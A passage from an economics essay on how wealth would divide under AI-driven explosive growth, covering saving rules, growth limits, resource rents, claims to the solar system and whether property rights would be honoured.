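A fund that owns the fastest-growing firms and pays out 5 percent a year, as American foundations must and university endowments roughly do, keeps up far better than a saver who can only hold the index and spends nothing. When returns are this unequal, access to those firms matters much more than spending less. But a fund can lose this advantage if it treats its return as income to spend. A fund with Norway's rule, which ties spending to the expected return, would start in the first row of the table and move to the fourth if its managers came to expect a 60 percent return.

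Giving everyone the same shares wouldn't keep wealth equal if people could sell them. An example in Astral Codex Ten assumes that investments grow about a thousandfold a year and that every person receives $50,000 a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million by the start of the second year, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next $50,000.

Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that governments might need to cap spending rates so that people don't use up the assets they and their heirs will live on. They note that such limits are almost unheard of today, except that Americans can't withdraw their Social Security savings while they are young. Anthropic's listing placed a similar but temporary limit on insiders. Most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and larger holders for up to a year, with some exceptions. A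 permanent limit would be harder to enforce, because owners who couldn't sell their shares might still borrow against them and spend the loans.

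## When would the loss stop?

A fund that pays out 5 percent of its value each year loses ground to Ada as long as she can keep reinvesting at a high return, but she can't do that forever. An economy that doubled every year for a century would grow to about 10^30 times its present size. It would run out of energy, land and raw materials long before then.

As before, if Ben saves a fixed fraction of his income, what he has left when growth ends depends on how much growth is still to come. If he spends a fixed fraction of his wealth, it depends on how many years that growth takes.

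### A billionfold to go

In a post for Forethought, Davidson roughly estimates how much growth remains. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If people could harness all the energy the sun gives off, he writes, economic output could rise by a factor of a billion, or almost 30 doublings, assuming that raw materials did not run short first.

When Ada's wealth multiplies by G, an owner who saves a fraction q of income falls behind her by a factor of G^(1 − q). If G is a billion, an owner who saves 90 percent of income falls behind by a factor of about 8, and one who saves half falls behind by a factor of about 32,000.

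Suppose an owner spends 4 percent of their wealth each year. If Ada's wealth doubles every year, the growth lasts 30 years, and the ratio of the spender's wealth to hers falls to about 30 percent of its starting value. If her wealth grows by 10 percent a year, the growth lasts 207 years, and the ratio falls to about 0.03 percent of its starting value.

The billion is only illustrative. It measures growth from an economy that already uses all the sunlight reaching Earth, and people today use energy at roughly a ten-thousandth of that rate. Each entry in the table gives an owner's final wealth as a percentage of Ada's, if the two start with equal wealth. The first row is for an economy that never leaves Earth, and the last is for an economy that starts from today's energy use and grows to use the sun's whole output.

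| Growth still to come | Saves 90% of income | Saves half of income | Spends 4% of wealth, Ada doubles yearly | Spends 4% of wealth, Ada grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 40% | 1% | 59% | 2.5% |
| 1 billion-fold | 13% | 0.003% | 30% | 0.03% |
| 10 trillion-fold | 5% | 0.00003% | 18% | 0.0006% |

An error in the limit matters less for owners who save more. If the limit turns out to be ten times higher, an owner who saves 90 percent of income ends up with a fifth less relative to Ada than estimated, and one who saves half ends up with two thirds less. Output could also keep growing after energy use leveled off, if people found ways to get more value from the same energy.

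Ada's fortune can grow by more than the whole economy does. If people like her start with 1 percent of all wealth and end up with nearly all of it while total wealth grows a billionfold, their wealth grows about a hundred billionfold. An owner who saves half his income then falls behind them by a factor of about 320,000.

Growth would probably slow down before it stopped. A doubling that takes a year costs the owner who spends 4 percent of wealth about 4 percent of his ratio to Ada, but a doubling that takes ten years costs a third of it. A few slow doublings at the end could therefore do him more harm than the boom. (All these figures assume equal returns. If larger fortunes earned more, Ben would reach the limit much further behind.)

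### When nobody can build more of what is scarce

Machines are the main form of wealth in these calculations, and an owner who saves can always build more. Near the limit, the scarce resource would be land, minerals or sunlight, which nobody can make.

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that natural resources (fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture) earned less than 5 percent of world income, with no trend over half a century in which the world's population doubled. They expect no large rise, but they consider future populations close to past sizes, not an economy thousands of times larger.

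For now, Trammell and Patel accept the 5 percent figure for the resource share. The share would be much higher if it included urban land, but they attribute that land's value mostly to the people nearby. They presume the share would rise to 100 percent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories, although it might stay low for a long time first.

The output formula used earlier for machines and workers shows how this could happen. Replace the workers with a fixed stock of natural resources that earns 5 percent of income at the start, and set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5, so that machines are a poor substitute for resources. With M for the number of machines relative to the start, output is

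Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05)

The table assumes that machines earn 60 percent a year at first and that technology does not change.

| Machines | Output | Return on machines | Resource owners' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 29% | 34% |
| 100 | 17 | 1.7% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 98% |

Output can never pass 20 times its starting level, however many machines people build. Ada's return collapses, so she loses her advantage from reinvesting. The rent on an acre rises about 280-fold by the time there are a hundred times as many machines.

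The flat resource share of the past fifty years doesn't rule this out. Better seeds let an acre feed more people, which has the same effect in the formula as adding acres. The share can stay at 5 percent while such inventions keep pace with the number of machines, and it would rise once they fell behind.

An owner who wanted to keep a stake in the economy after growth ended would therefore need to hold resources as well as machines, and preferably buy them before other people expected the rents to rise. Trammell and Patel calculate that the price of a median American house, about $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. But nobody knows which resources will be scarce. If they turn out to be sunny desert, copper or the orbits closest to the sun, the pasture would do little to preserve Ben's stake.

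### Living off the yield

Suppose growth has ended and Ben owns a tenth of the world's solar land. He can spend everything his land yields this year and still own a tenth next year. During the boom, spending his whole return would have left him far behind, because Ada would have used hers to build more machines. Now she has nothing to build, so she can gain on him only by buying land that he sells.

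Whether he sells depends on his spending habit. If he spends half his income, he never needs to sell, so his long decline relative to Ada ends when growth does. If he spends 4 percent of his wealth a year, the decline may never end.

To see why, suppose that Ben and Ada own all the land and that Ada spends nothing. Nobody can add to the stock of land or usefully build more machines, so Ben must be consuming everything the economy yields. If he owns a share s of the land, and all the land together is worth P, then

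yearly yield = 0.04 × s × P

and the yield as a fraction of the land's price is 0.04 × s. When he owns half, the land yields 2 percent of its price, so he has to sell 2 percent of his holding each year to pay for the rest of his spending. When he owns a tenth, the land yields only 0.4 percent, and he sells 3.6 percent of his holding a year. Ada buys what he sells, and his wealth halves relative to hers every 17 years, exactly as it did during the boom.

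Ada's buying also makes selling more attractive by raising land prices. A plot that earns $50,000 a year is worth $2.5 million at a 2 percent yield and $12.5 million at a 0.4 percent yield. An owner who borrows against the plot to spend more only postpones the sale.

### Dividing the solar system

Nobody yet owns the sunlight that misses Earth, so shares at the end of growth would depend largely on how people divided it. Davidson considers a leading country that claims resources in proportion to its output. If it produces 60 percent of world output, it takes 60 percent of the solar system, and its share doesn't change.

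Such a division could still matter a great deal, because it would make the shares of that moment permanent. Suppose a technological lead has given one country 90 percent of world output. Without new resources, it eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up by copying its methods. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, copying no longer helps them catch up.

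Ben's share would depend heavily on the date of the division. Suppose he starts with as much wealth as Ada and spends half his income, and that capital doubles every year. A division in proportion to wealth would give him half if it took place at the start, but 3 percent ten years later.

A race could widen the gap further. Economists often model a contest by assuming that each side's share of the prize is proportional to its resources raised to some power n. When n is 1, shares stay as they are. When n is 2, a country with 60 percent of output gets 69 percent of the prize. For that country to get more than 90 percent, the kind of outcome Davidson asks about, n would have to be at least 5.4. He finds it plausible that a race in space would be that one-sided, but he does not try to settle the question.

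*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an early lead in building a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar panels orbiting the sun, would be hard to close. Panels would power the mining of asteroids for material to make more panels, so nearly all the growth would come at the end. In one published plan, 99 percent of the material arrives in the last 4 of 31 years. The post estimates that four years after panels start being used to make more panels, the first builder would have about 80 times its original panel area. If the first builder had invested $500 million, a rival starting then would need $40 billion to catch up. Whoever built closer to the sun could also shade everyone else's panels.

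Readers of the post raised good objections. One pointed out that any country with self-copying machines in space could also use them on Earth, and that its rivals would not wait a year to start their own. Another compared today's plans for mining in space to a medieval blacksmith planning a modern battery factory. Davidson himself commented that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that one country could gain a decisive lead before space mattered.

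The estimates of construction time are the weakest part of the case. The post estimates that a full swarm would take 20 to 60 years to build, but describes that range as a subjective opinion. As with countries on Earth, a six-month head start would be modest if panels took a year to collect the energy used to make them, and overwhelming if they took a week.

### Would anyone honour the claims?

A share of the solar system can only stay fixed if other people respect it, and the present law is unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate space. According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, lawyers dispute whether this binds private owners, and whether someone may own material once they have dug it up. Space4Peace's *The race to mine the moon is on* reports that an American law of 2015 gave citizens rights to the resources they extract, and that Luxembourg, the United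 Arab Emirates and Japan followed. Stanford counted fifty signatories to the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of non-binding principles, but Russia and China had not signed. *Governance in Space* (Osburg and Lee, 2022) warns that rival sets of rules could make conflict more likely, and urges the United States and its allies to write theirs first.

Some people doubt that ownership would survive even on Earth. In *On Owning Galaxies* (2026), Simon Lermen criticised the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributed it to a lack of imagination. In the comments, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended the idea as one possibility. He expects that if AI companies succeed in making their systems obedient, they will have trained them to serve users and obey the law. The people in charge would mostly be rich, and nobody would have time to replace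 the economic system during the transition, so money might keep its value.

Others replied that whoever could change the AI systems' instructions would have little reason to protect everyone else's shares. Alexander's argument is more convincing for the first years than for the distant future. If a claim has a 1 percent chance of being voided each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

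Even secure claims would not stay evenly spread if owners could sell them. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, people own tradable claims to space and the wealthy buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The post proposes that nobody should be able to sell, pledge or lease out their claim, just as Americans cannot sign away their Social Security benefits. It also suggests leaving most of space unclaimed and dividing it in stages, so that people who lost out in the first round would have another chance. A commenter objected that someone could win later rounds by making copies of themselves.

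Enforcement would get harder with distance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone seized a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Settlers might also burn much of what they claimed to reach the next star sooner. Such a race would favour owners who want only to acquire more and leave little for anyone who stops to consume. The proposal is to put an AI system on every departing spacecraft, powerful enough to stop the colony from taking what belongs to others. This would keep shares fixed, but a mistake in the rules could last forever. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the systems would enforce only a few narrow rules. Without such an enforcer, owners would have to defend their own claims, and Ben would have less to spend on defence than Ada.
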